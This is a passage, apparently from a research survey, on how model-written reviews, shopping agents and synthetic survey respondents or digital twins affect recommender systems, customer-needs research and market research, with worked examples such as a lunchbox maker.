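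The star ratings used in training and testing all came from real guests, so the results apply to generated text paired with genuine ratings, not to fake reviews, which would also train a recommender on false ratings. The experiment also replaced every review, while most estimates for Amazon and Yelp put the machine-written share at a few percent, so current levels would probably have a smaller effect. One small model wrote all the text, and a stronger one might write with more variety.

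### Recommenders that favor machine-written descriptions

The hotel experiment was also a single pass, so the recommender's suggestions never influenced where guests stayed or what they wrote next. On a real site, people choose mostly from what the recommender shows them, and their choices become its next training data. Such loops caused problems before language models were common. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) describes how they strengthen a bias toward popular items and make users' recommendations more alike, generally with a stronger effect on users in a minority group.

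Generated text adds another bias for the loop to amplify. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied product descriptions from Amazon's health, beauty and sports categories. They asked ChatGPT and three other models to rewrite the descriptions, with no further instructions. They trained recommenders on the human descriptions, then had the recommenders rank the human and generated versions together. The hotel experiment could not reveal a preference between the two kinds of text, because each test used only one kind for all hotels.

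The recommenders usually ranked the rewritten version higher. One recommender's ranking score for health products was 32.7 for the human descriptions and 47.6 for ChatGPT's, where 100 would mean that the right item always came first. ChatGPT's versions scored higher in 21 of 24 combinations of recommender, text-reading program and product category, and the three exceptions were by small margins. Rewrites by the other three models scored higher in every combination with a reported result.

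People did not seem to share this preference. Zhou et al. asked three colleagues per category which version of a product they would be more likely to buy, using 50 examples in each category, and concluded that the rewriting did not affect people's choices. The check was small and used colleagues rather than customers. But if the result holds more widely, a seller can gain exposure by having a model rewrite a description, without offering buyers anything they value more.

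Researchers call this tendency source bias, a term from work on search engines. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that search models implicitly treat predictable text as relevant. Language models tend to produce text that is predictable to other language models, so their writing would have an advantage regardless of its content. As its title suggests, the paper links the bias to how developers train the search model. If the same is true of recommenders, a business could reduce the bias by changing how it trains its recommender.

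Zhou and colleagues then simulated the loop. In each round, simulated users clicked on recommended items, and the researchers retrained the recommender on those clicks. The preference for rewritten text grew with each round until it leveled off. Even recommenders that had initially slightly favored human descriptions of beauty products came to favor the rewritten ones. Recommendation quality also fell as rewritten text became dominant.

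The main simulation probably exaggerates the speed of this change. It assumes that users look only at the top item, so whichever version ranks first gets all the clicks. Real shoppers scroll down, and some would click on the human version. The pattern also appeared with three other click models fitted to data, which makes it less likely that this assumption alone produced the result. However, none of the loops included real shoppers, so the simulations show how a bias could grow but not how fast it grows on an actual site.

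As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever the recommender scores the two versions of a product differently:

$$\text{penalty} = |f(s, i') - f(s, i)|$$

Here $f$ is the recommender's score, $s$ is the user's history, $i$ is the original description and $i'$ is its rewritten copy. A second penalty does the same for rewritten items in the user's history. A site can apply the method without knowing which descriptions a model wrote, which helps because detectors are unreliable. In the simulated loop, the method kept human and model-written text in balance, while earlier corrections eventually made the recommender favor human text too strongly.

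The penalty works well if both versions contain the same facts. If a business applied it to reviews and the rewritten lunchbox review left out the broken hinge, the recommender would learn to score both reviews the same and so to ignore the hinge. The penalty can make competition between human and generated text fairer, but it cannot restore details lost in the rewriting.

### When shopping agents make the choices

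Clicks and purchases can also stop reflecting people's preferences when people let software choose for them. A shopper may accept whatever an assistant puts in the basket, or a listener may leave autoplay on. The platform records these events the same way it records deliberate choices. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes what happens when a platform repeatedly retrains its recommender on such records.

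Their model considers one type of situation, such as parents looking for a school lunchbox. In each round, the training data contain $N$ choices by people and $\hat{N}$ choices by agents, so the agents' share is $\alpha = \hat{N}/(N+\hat{N})$. The agents choose at random according to the probabilities in the previous version of the recommender. The new version then copies the frequencies in the combined data. Han and colleagues measure concentration by

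$$S = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of choosing product $k$. This is the chance that two independent choices are the same. With ten equally popular lunchboxes $S$ is 0.1, and if everyone ends up with the same one it is 1.

Their Proposition 4 states that expected concentration rises with every round of retraining. Han and colleagues conclude that long-run variety depends on the share of interactions made by people. The proof assumes that people's tastes never change, that the agents' share stays constant and that the recommender reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly. It also assumes that no one rejects an agent's choice. (Loops in which people select among model outputs behave differently.)

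In this model, concentration rises because of sampling error. A product that people happen to choose less often than usual in one round gets a lower probability in the next, and agents then repeat that accident. Han and colleagues' formula implies that, after many rounds, concentration exceeds its original level $S_0$ by

$$\frac{(1+2\alpha)(1-S_0)}{N(1+\alpha)+\alpha}$$

Suppose there are ten equally popular lunchboxes, 100 human choices and 100 agent choices. Fitting the first recommender to the human choices raises expected concentration from 0.1 to 0.109, and even endless retraining raises it only to 0.112. With 10,000 choices of each kind, the increase would be negligible.

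There is also a mismatch between the proposition and its proof. The main text describes fresh human choices in every round, but the proof uses the same $N$ choices each time. If the choices are fresh, a similar calculation gives a long-run excess of

$$\frac{1-S_0}{N(1+\alpha)+\alpha}$$

which is lower than the excess after the first round. In the lunchbox example, concentration would rise to 0.109 and then fall back to 0.106. The proposition therefore fits a company that keeps retraining on an old set of human choices and adds its agents' output. It does not hold for one that collects the same number of new human choices every round.

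Variety still depends on the human share if agents replace people's choices instead of adding to them. Suppose the shop records 200 lunchbox choices every round, and the people who still decide for themselves choose afresh each time. By the second formula, long-run concentration is about 0.105 with no agents, 0.106 if agents make half the choices, 0.123 if they make 90%, and 0.28 if they make 99%. The last figure is about the same as if only three or four equally popular lunchboxes remained. With 200,000 choices per round, even a 99% agent share would hardly matter. The danger is therefore greatest in niches where few people still choose for themselves.

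Real agents could narrow choices much faster than this model predicts. In the model, each product's average share stays at the level people would choose, and chance determines which products lose out. Han and colleagues also warn that recommendations could drift toward the agent's own habits, but the proof does not cover that. Suppose 60% of people prefer lunchbox A and 40% prefer B, and agents always choose the more popular one. If agents make half the purchases, A's share of recorded sales rises to 80%, however many customers there are. Another result in the same paper suggests that recommenders built like language models can also give popular items disproportionate exposure, although it assumes that later training does not correct an early advantage.

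Han and colleagues advise managers to monitor concentration and drift over time. Monitoring would reveal the jump from 60% to 80%, but not whether agents or a change in taste had caused it. To find out, the shop would have to record whether a person or an agent made each choice. The human half of its records would still show 60% for A if the people who choose for themselves have the same tastes as those who delegate. But if the people who use agents are mostly hurried parents who prefer B, the human half would overstate the demand for A. The shop would then have to ask those parents what they prefer, or look at what they return.

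## Finding out what customers need: models that read reviews and models that write them

A recommender only has to predict what people will choose or rate highly, but a product team also has to know what customers are trying to do and where existing products fall short. A trained language model can extract this from real reviews about as well as professional analysts can. Model-written reviews are much less useful for this because they tend to cover a narrower range and contain no new facts about customers.

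### How analysts turn remarks into needs

Market researchers call the work of finding out what customers need "voice-of-the-customer research." They define a customer need as a short statement of a benefit the customer wants, worded so that it doesn't prescribe a solution. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2026) gives the example of a toothbrush buyer who complained that the new model lacked the old one's 30-second timer. The analyst recorded a need to know how long to spend on each step of brushing. A timer would meet that need, but so might a light or something no company has tried.

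Analysts pick out the informative sentences in reviews and interview transcripts and restate each one as a need. This can produce hundreds or thousands of statements, which they merge until about 80 to 120 remain and then sort into groups. Companies usually survey customers afterwards to find out which needs matter most, because how often a need comes up is at best weakly related to its importance. The first task is therefore to find as many needs as possible, including those that only one customer mentions. Timoshenko and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which each analyst found, on average, only 54% of the needs on the final list.

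### A model trained to restate real remarks

Timoshenko and colleagues trained a model to restate customer remarks as needs. They started with Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, and used 1,549 remarks from ten product categories, each paired with the need that a professional analyst had drawn from it. They also included 47 remarks that contained no need, each paired with an empty answer, to discourage the model from inventing needs.

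They then tested the model on wood stain, a category absent from the training data. Three professional evaluators compared statements by analysts, the trained model and the original Vicuna without knowing which was which. These are the results for 90 review sentences in which analysts had found a need:

| Share of statements that evaluators accepted as | Analysts | Trained model | Original Vicuna |
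|---|---|---|---|
| A customer need | 81% | 92% | 33% |
| Detailed enough | 94% | 89% | 73% |
| Based on the review | 91% | 98% | 90% |

The original Vicuna usually stuck to the review but stated the need too vaguely. Where an analyst wrote "Able to see what surface areas I have already covered", Vicuna wrote "Easy to see coverage". The evaluators worked for the firm that had supplied the training examples, so the trained model may have scored somewhat higher because it had learned the firm's house style. That would not explain its high score for staying close to the review. The trained model did about as well in a second blind test, on toothbrushes and toothpaste.

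In *Computational KJ-Hō*, Ban (2026) also argues that general-purpose models miss distinctions that skilled researchers draw, though this is a proposal supported only by preliminary studies. Newer models may need less training for the task than Vicuna did.

The evaluators also saw 60 sentences for which the analysts had written no need. To keep the test blind, Timoshenko and colleagues substituted a real wood-stain need chosen at random for the missing analyst's version. The evaluators accepted most of these substitutes as customer needs but judged that almost none followed from the review. Since a well-worded need may not be one that a particular customer expressed, someone has to check it against the original remark.

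The trained model's other advantage was that it could process more sentences. It processed all 14,341, while the analysts worked from 1,000 that software had selected for being informative and varied. The combined results contained 117 distinct needs in 30 groups. The model's statements covered about 99 of the needs and all 30 groups, and the analysts' covered 57 needs and 24 groups. If only one sentence in 5,000 mentions a need, a random 1,000 sentences have an 18% chance of including it, and 14,341 have a 94% chance. Because the model had 14 times as many sentences to work with, this comparison doesn't show that it was better at interpreting each one.

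In a later project, the research firm used a trained model to analyze 20 interviews for an association of product developers. The final list of needs showed that veteran members' acronyms made newcomers feel like outsiders, and the association changed how it integrates new members. The firm and the association thought the model was better than analysts at finding niche needs, although they did not run a blind test of this.

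All of these needs came from real people's words. Timoshenko and colleagues report that neither version of the model could state needs with enough nuance without source text. When they entered the closing line of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the original Vicuna recognized it and suggested needs such as redemption. The trained model replied "a better rest". It had learned to restate whatever it received, which suits the job, but it would presumably also turn an invented complaint in a fake review into an equally well-worded need.

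### What models write when they play the customer

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had two versions of Llama-2 each invent 100 customers and write each customer's review of an imaginary coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the chat version had also gone through alignment training, including RLHF, to make it a safer and more helpful assistant.

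| | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Sentiment of reviews, from −1 to +1 | −0.75 to +0.97 | Almost all near +1 |
| Clusters of similar sentences | 14 | 6 |

The chat version's reviews were about four times as long as the base version's, but they kept repeating phrases such as "game changer". The base version wrote more varied reviews, but they weren't necessarily more accurate. Four out of five of its invented customers were men, and the machine has no real buyers to compare them with.

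Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared model-written book reviews with real ones. They took 742 books with ten Goodreads reviews each and asked several models to review the same books from the title alone. They used software to score the sentiment of each review, then counted the books whose average score was in the most positive band, above 0.95 out of 1. Based on the human reviews, 2.8% of the books were in that band, compared with 5.9% for a base version of Llama-2, 82.1% for the chat version and 100% for GPT-4.

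Asking the chat version to write as various named people reduced its figure to 58.1%. Wu and colleagues also made the word choice more random, but at the most random setting only about half of the chat version's reviews passed a check for coherent text. A business could avoid much of the excess praise by supplying real star ratings. Ziv and colleagues did this for their hotel reviews, which were only slightly more positive than the human ones.

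Mohammadi blamed RLHF for the lost variety, but later work found that a model can lose much of it earlier in training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. One line of versions lost 62% of its diversity of meaning before any preference training, in the first stage after basic training, when it learned from example answers by only two other models. A second line learned from more sources and lost less at that stage but more during preference training. Both ended with a little over a third of the base model's diversity.

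Varied wording can hide this loss. On a story-writing task, one line's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some loss of diversity is welcome. On one programming test, Karouzos and colleagues attributed only 38% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to fewer wrong ones. Losing unusual complaints from reviews has no such benefit, because those complaints aren't wrong answers.

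The narrowing may also be avoidable. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that further preference training of a Llama 3.1 model did not sharply reduce the number of meaningfully different answers and sometimes raised it. But that model had already been through alignment training, so the result doesn't show what the earlier stages removed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that additional training can correct a model's level of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each and then draw from that list. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) is more pessimistic about existing techniques and notes that what models write about minoritized groups is particularly uniform.

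Even if one of these methods works well, a product team also needs each complaint to appear about as often as its own customers have it. A general diversity score doesn't measure this or show which complaints have disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) count how often models mention each of 48 topics before and after alignment and related training. They studied proposed solutions to climate change, but a company could compare complaints in real and generated reviews the same way.

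### Synthetic reviews for privacy

One of the better reasons to generate reviews is to share or train on realistic text without exposing customers. To try this, Atwal, Tieu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet real reviews as examples in *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Review Generation with Diverse Writing Styles Using LLMs*. They wrote a basic prompt, then a stricter one that required variety. For GPT-4o, they also built an adaptive prompt that added instructions whenever a batch failed one of their tests.

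Atwal and colleagues measured variety mainly by linking all the reviews in a network and averaging the distance in meaning between linked reviews. GPT-4o's reviews scored 0.00008 with the basic prompt, 0.00003 with the stricter one and 0.0009 with the adaptive one. The 2.5 million real Amazon reviews scored 0.064, about 70 times the best synthetic result. This ratio is only a rough guide because they trained a separate measuring model on each data set. A search for duplicates would have missed the lack of variety, since 99.8% of the reviews from the adaptive prompt were distinct.

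Another measure seems to show the opposite, mostly because the two sets differ so much in size. Distinct words made up 24% of all words in the adaptive set but only 0.4% in the real reviews, since millions of reviews inevitably repeat common words. A company that wants a fair comparison needs samples of equal size, both measured with the same model.

The synthetic reviews preserved the link between text and star rating much better. Atwal and colleagues scored how closely the share of positive reviews followed a steady rise from one star to five. The synthetic sets scored between 0.89 and 0.92, and the real reviews scored 0.90.

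More realistic reviews also mentioned family members, body measurements and clothing sizes more often. Invented details expose nobody, but some of these came from the examples. One real customer had bought a bow tie for a daughter, and the synthetic version described a beanie for a daughter. Atwal and colleagues also treat customers whose reviews resemble nobody else's as a privacy risk, and these may be the customers with unusual needs. A synthetic data set could preserve a complaint that hundreds of people share without identifying any of them, but it is harder to preserve one person's unusual complaint and also hide who made it.

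### Scarce data and trial runs

Companies sometimes have very little real feedback. Microsoft's Product Desirability Toolkit asks people to pick five adjectives that describe a product and explain their choices. In *Utilizing Large Language Models to Synthesize Product Desirability Datasets*, Hastings, Weitl-Harms and colleagues (2024) list existing data sets with responses from between 10 and 56 people each. They had GPT-4o-mini write three sets of 1,000 reviews of an imaginary software product, for 6 to 11 cents per set.

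For two of the three sets, the researchers specified how positive each review should be. For the third, they supplied an adjective and the model derived a target from it. GPT-4o-mini then scored the finished reviews, and its scores correlated with the targets at 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The model could therefore write to a given sentiment and recognize the result, but Hastings and colleagues did not compare the reviews with human ones. In the set with the highest correlation, 79% of the reviews began with "I recently", though that set also did best on the measures of text variety.

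The data were still useful for testing the analysis. At first, Hastings and colleagues had the model score each adjective and then adjust the score to fit the review. In one case, the model raised the score for "Undesirable" from 0.10 to 0.80, although the review was a complaint. They found 57 adjustments of at least 0.5 and switched to a simpler prompt. A company that makes this kind of mistake on synthetic reviews of an imaginary product can correct it before spending money on real respondents. But Hastings and colleagues warn against using the data for real decisions about marketing or product development.

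### Which questions generated reviews can answer

Discovering customer needs depends on rare, specific and unexpected remarks. The usual argument against using generated reviews for this is that models are least likely to write such remarks. The argument is right about rare remarks, but models can write specific ones when prompted. Meng and colleagues prompted a model to add slang, typing mistakes and invented memories to its fake reviews. Generated reviews can therefore be very detailed, but the details aren't evidence that anything happened.

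Generated remarks can still be useful as guesses. Many customers never write a review, so a generated remark may suggest a need that the company's own reviews don't mention. The company can ask customers about that need in a survey, and a wrong guess wastes one question. The danger is counting generated remarks as if customers had made them.

The table assumes that a company generates reviews from real star ratings and a product description, without any customer text.

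| Business question | Can generated reviews answer it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Are customers satisfied overall? | Yes, but the ratings already do | Measured: generated text follows the score it is given |
| Which known features do buyers usually care about? | Often, for familiar products | Inference from models' general knowledge |
| How many customers care about each feature? | Not reliably | Inference, supported by distorted topics in generated book reviews |
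| Has a new fault appeared? | No | Inference: the inputs don't mention it |
| Has someone found an unforeseen use? | No, except by a lucky guess | Inference, for the same reason |
| What do small groups of customers need? | Poorly | Measured narrowing in other tasks; the loss of particular needs is inference |

None of these studies directly tested whether generated reviews leave out customer needs. A company could test this by having analysts extract needs from real and generated reviews of the same product, without telling them which reviews are which. It would then ask a new group of customers about every need found in only one set of reviews. If many customers confirmed needs found only in the generated reviews, the case against using such reviews to discover needs would be weaker than it now looks.

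## Simulated shoppers and digital twins in market research

A company can also skip the reviews and use a model to generate answers to its survey questions. These synthetic respondents can rank similar products by average appeal almost as well as a second panel of people. They are much worse at showing how customers differ, even when each is a digital twin built from hundreds of a real person's answers.

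### Early tests on voters and laptop buyers

An influential early test came from political science. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real participants in a US election survey and had it answer as those people might, a method they called silicon sampling. Tigre and Souto put the correlation between the synthetic and human answers at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at only about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. A likely reason is that a partisan's vote is much easier to predict from such a description than an independent's.

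Tigre and Souto report that Bisbee and colleagues found two more problems in 2024, using data from the same election survey. Synthetic answers for people with the same profile varied much less than real ones, and the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. Analysts estimate such links with regression, which measures how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as income, when the others stay the same. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly between the synthetic and the human data, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all the estimates, had the opposite sign. A lunchbox maker with a reversed estimate for income might advertise its most expensive model to the parents least likely to buy it.

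The same data show that a model can get the difference between two groups right and still get both groups' scores wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, real Democrats gave the Democratic Party an average of 73 and real Republicans gave it 22. GPT-3.5 exaggerated the gap, with averages of 90 and 19. GPT-4's averages were 84 and 33, so the gap was almost exactly right but both scores were about 11 points too high.

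Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, applied the idea to shopping. They ran conjoint surveys with about 300 people each and put matching questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each question offered two products and the option to buy neither. From the choices they estimated how much a feature raises a product's score with buyers and how much each extra dollar lowers it. Together these give the amount buyers would pay for the feature:

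$$\text{willingness to pay} = \frac{\text{rise in score from the feature}}{\text{fall in score per extra dollar}}$$

In a pilot with an earlier GPT model, fluoride raised a toothpaste's score by 1.647, and each additional dollar in price lowered it by 0.484. Dividing the first number by the second gives the amount simulated buyers would pay for fluoride, $3.40. In an earlier survey of real people, the figure was $3.27.

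The match was less close with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the amount simulated buyers would pay rose to $4.42. When the questions also varied the flavor, it rose to $8.20, compared with $2.60 for people in the matching survey. The simulated buyers also liked pancake-flavored toothpaste, while the human buyers did not.

The laptop results were just as uneven. Brand and colleagues found that the simulated buyers valued storage and memory at 64% to 90% of the human figures. But they would pay less for a MacBook than for a Microsoft Surface, and less for a larger screen, while people preferred the MacBook and the larger screen. The threefold overestimate for a built-in projector, mentioned earlier, comes from this study too. (Two of the three authors work at Microsoft.)

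Brand and colleagues then trained the model further on the human answers from one survey. This brought its answers closer to people's views of new features, such as the projector, in the same product category, but did not help with new categories. They also tried several ways to make it reflect differences by gender, income and politics, but none gave usable results.

The October 2025 version of the paper's abstract called the estimates "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". The April 2026 revision describes them as "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and recommends models as a supplement to human studies.

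### Turning a written answer into a rating

The best large-scale results for simulated shoppers come from Benjamin Maier and colleagues in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys, each about one idea for a new personal care product. In total, 9,300 Americans, between 150 and 400 per survey, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. The researchers work at PyMC Labs, which developed the method, and at Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. Both companies could benefit if the method works, but PyMC Labs has published the code, so others can test it on their own surveys.

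When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always chose 3, whereas most people had chosen 4 or 5. They therefore let the model answer in words and converted the words into a rating:

1. The model receives a customer's age, gender, location and, where known, income and ethnicity. It also receives the product presentation.
2. It writes a short reply to the question "How likely are you to purchase the product?"
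3. A separate program turns the reply into a list of numbers, as Sentence-BERT did with the hotel reviews. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, from an unlikely purchase to a likely one.
4. A formula turns the similarities between the reply and the five statements into probabilities.

They call the method semantic similarity rating. If $\gamma_r$ is the cosine similarity between the reply and the statement for rating $r$, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating $r$ is

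$$p_r = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

Suppose a simulated parent writes "I'd probably buy this lunchbox, but it's a bit expensive", and the similarities to statements 1 to 5 are 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.65. Subtracting 0.52 from each leaves 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.13, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0% for a rating of 1, 7.5% for a 2, 20% for a 3, 40% for a 4 and 32.5% for a 5, with an average rating of about 4.0. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would be nearly equal, because the raw similarities are so close together. Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

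Semantic similarity rating made the spread of ratings much more realistic. At each point on the scale, the researchers compared the share of people who gave that rating or lower with the share of simulated shoppers who did. The largest gap averaged 74 percentage points when GPT-4o gave a number and 12 points with semantic similarity rating.

But part of that spread comes from the formula. If every simulated parent wrote the same sentence about the lunchbox, the formula would still spread their ratings over several points of the scale. So a realistic spread does not show that simulated shoppers disagree with one another the way real ones do.

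### What "90%" measures

Companies run such surveys mainly to find out which ideas people like best. The 57 products were hard to rank because their average ratings were typically 0.1 to 0.2 points away from 4.0, so a second human panel would produce a somewhat different order just because it included different people.

Maier and colleagues estimated how different it would be. They split each human panel at random into two halves and calculated how closely the 57 averages from one half correlated with those from the other. They then compared one human half with an equally large sample of simulated shoppers, and repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times. Their main measure is

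$$\text{correlation attainment} = \frac{\text{average correlation between simulated and human panels}}{\text{average correlation between two human panels}}$$

GPT-4o reached 90% with semantic similarity rating, which means its simulated shoppers predicted the human averages nine-tenths as well as another group of 75 to 200 people did. It does not mean the model got 90% of the answers or rankings right. The simulated shoppers' plain correlation with the human averages was about 0.72, which implies that two halves of a human panel correlated at roughly 0.8.

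Another human group is also not the best possible predictor, because it has sampling error. A forecaster who knew every product's true average would have no such error and would correlate with half of the human sample at about $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89. GPT-4o's score would be about 81% when measured against that limit, which is still a strong result for a method that needs no human answers about the new product.

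Maier and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on half of the surveys, using customers' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. On the other half, the program reached 65%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. The difference suggests that GPT-4o drew useful information from the product descriptions and did more than recognize popular types of product.

It is less clear that collecting written answers first improves the ranking. When GPT-4o saw the product slides, semantic similarity rating scored 90% and direct numerical ratings scored 82%. When it received only the text of the slides, direct ratings scored higher, at 89.6% to 82.5%. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, also found direct ratings by models more accurate, and sees the advantage of semantic similarity rating as independence, because a model no longer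 grades the answers. Maier and colleagues also tuned their reference statements by hand to these 57 surveys, so the statements might work less well on others.

The simulated averages are useful only when compared with one another. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.77, about 0.2 points below the human average. That error is at least as large as the typical product's distance from the human average. An error that affects all products equally doesn't change their ranking. But if a company compared a simulated score for a new lunchbox with last year's human score for an old one, the new lunchbox would be at a disadvantage.

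### Which customer groups the method reproduced

Middle-aged people were more likely to say they would buy than younger or older ones, and GPT-4o reproduced this pattern. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced it for younger people but not for older ones. Both models also gave lower ratings when the customer description mentioned money problems, as real people with such problems did.

The models did not consistently reproduce the patterns for gender, region and ethnicity, and Maier and colleagues warn against relying on synthetic panels for such groups. But the evidence is thin, because people's ratings varied little by gender or region, which left few differences to reproduce. Only nine of the 57 surveys recorded ethnicity.

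When the researchers left out the customer descriptions, Gemini rated nearly everything 4 or 5. Its ratings matched the human spread better than before, with an average largest difference of 9 points, but with the best set of reference statements, correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%. A company that checked only whether the spread of ratings looked realistic would have chosen the worse version.

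The descriptions therefore matter a great deal for ranking products, but perhaps not because of the information they contain about each customer. Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona responds more positively to everything. Assigning the descriptions at random would show whether they have to describe the right customers or whether any customer would do. Suchecki and Florès cite a similar effect in European survey data, where adding the country's name raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

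### Twins built from 500 answers

A digital twin receives far more information about a person than age and income. Two early studies reported encouraging results. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted their answers to a well-known social survey about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The startup Simile, which grew out of this work, raised $100 million in February 2026. Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people from more than 500 survey answers each, and released the data set publicly as Twin-2K-500. Those twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

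Neither percentage shows how much the personal information contributed, because a model can guess many answers without it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore measured what the twins added. Most of the team, including Toubia, are at Columbia University, so the test did not come from outsiders hostile to the technology.

Researchers invited participants from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, news and hiring by algorithm. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as willingness to share a particular article. 1,784 people took part, and GPT-4.1 acted as each person's twin, answering the same questions with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt. The participants came from Prolific, so a few of the human answers may be model-written.

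For each outcome, they calculated accuracy as one minus the average distance between twin and person, divided by the length of the scale. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores $1 - 1/6$, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether the people with high answers have twins with high answers. These are the averages:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
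|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers (digital twin) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers already score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. On a five-point scale, it amounts to being off by one point on average. The difference between the full twins and those built from 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. (The correlation in the third row is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

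The extra answers did improve the correlation, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model with only demographics answers 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, since the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people.

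Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can score high on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with. A company that wants to know who will buy its lunchbox needs the correlation across people.

The twins' group averages were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The mean of a random sample of $n$ people has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, so 0.35 corresponds to

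$$n = \frac{1}{0.35^2} \approx 8$$

people, which Peng and colleagues round to ten. Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink when the company adds more twins. For these outcomes, a survey of ten customers would have been about as informative about the average as the whole panel of twins.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the model's answer when given no personal information, but 0.252 away from the answer of the person it represented.

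The second is stereotyping. The full twins were only 0.132 away from the versions built from demographics alone, so GPT-4.1 seems to have relied heavily on demographics and made little use of the other answers. For the lunchbox maker, the twin of a young father whose record shows an unusual dislike of plastic might still answer like a typical young father.

Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. A company that sells to poorer households would get worse data than the averages suggest.

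The twins also leaned toward certain opinions, which Peng and colleagues call ideological bias. They trusted other people more than the real participants did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more positive about technology; for example, they found targeted advertising less intrusive. An advertising company that asked twins about a new tracking method could underestimate how much customers mind it.

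Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they didn't show two effects common among real shoppers. In the attraction effect, adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. In the compromise effect, people favor the middle option. Twins are therefore a poor way to test a price list that relies on the appeal of its middle option.

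A company might not notice that its digital twins behave differently from people if it tested them on famous experiments. People tend to stay with the default option. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins did the same in a classic experiment but not in a new one, and they think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training data. A convincing test therefore needs questions that no one has published.

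### Ranking products and telling people apart

Maier and colleagues' favorable results and the weak results for twins are compatible, because the two studies set different tasks. Suppose 200 parents rate three lunchboxes, and a model gives the same rating for every parent:

| Lunchbox | Parents' average rating | Model's rating for every parent |
|---|---|---|
| Leakproof, with compartments | 4.2 | 4.0 |
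| Leakproof, one compartment | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Not leakproof | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The model's ratings of the three lunchboxes correlate with the parents' average ratings at 0.999. But for each lunchbox, the model gives the same answer for all 200 parents, so its ratings don't show how the parents differ. It would be excellent for deciding which lunchbox to develop, but it couldn't help a company decide which parents to send an advertisement to.

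Real models are less extreme than this example, but the difference has the same cause. As with generated reviews, general knowledge helps a model predict what most people like, but not which parents dislike plastic, unless their earlier answers reveal it. Averaging over a panel also removes individual tastes, so the model can rank products without knowing those tastes.

Synthetic answers also tend to be closer to human ones when the topic is familiar. Tigre and Souto cite a test in which synthetic answers came within about 4 percentage points of the human result on a political question that pollsters often ask, but were 10 to 18 points off on new questions about immigration. Maier and colleagues likewise think their method worked because people often discuss products like toothpaste online.

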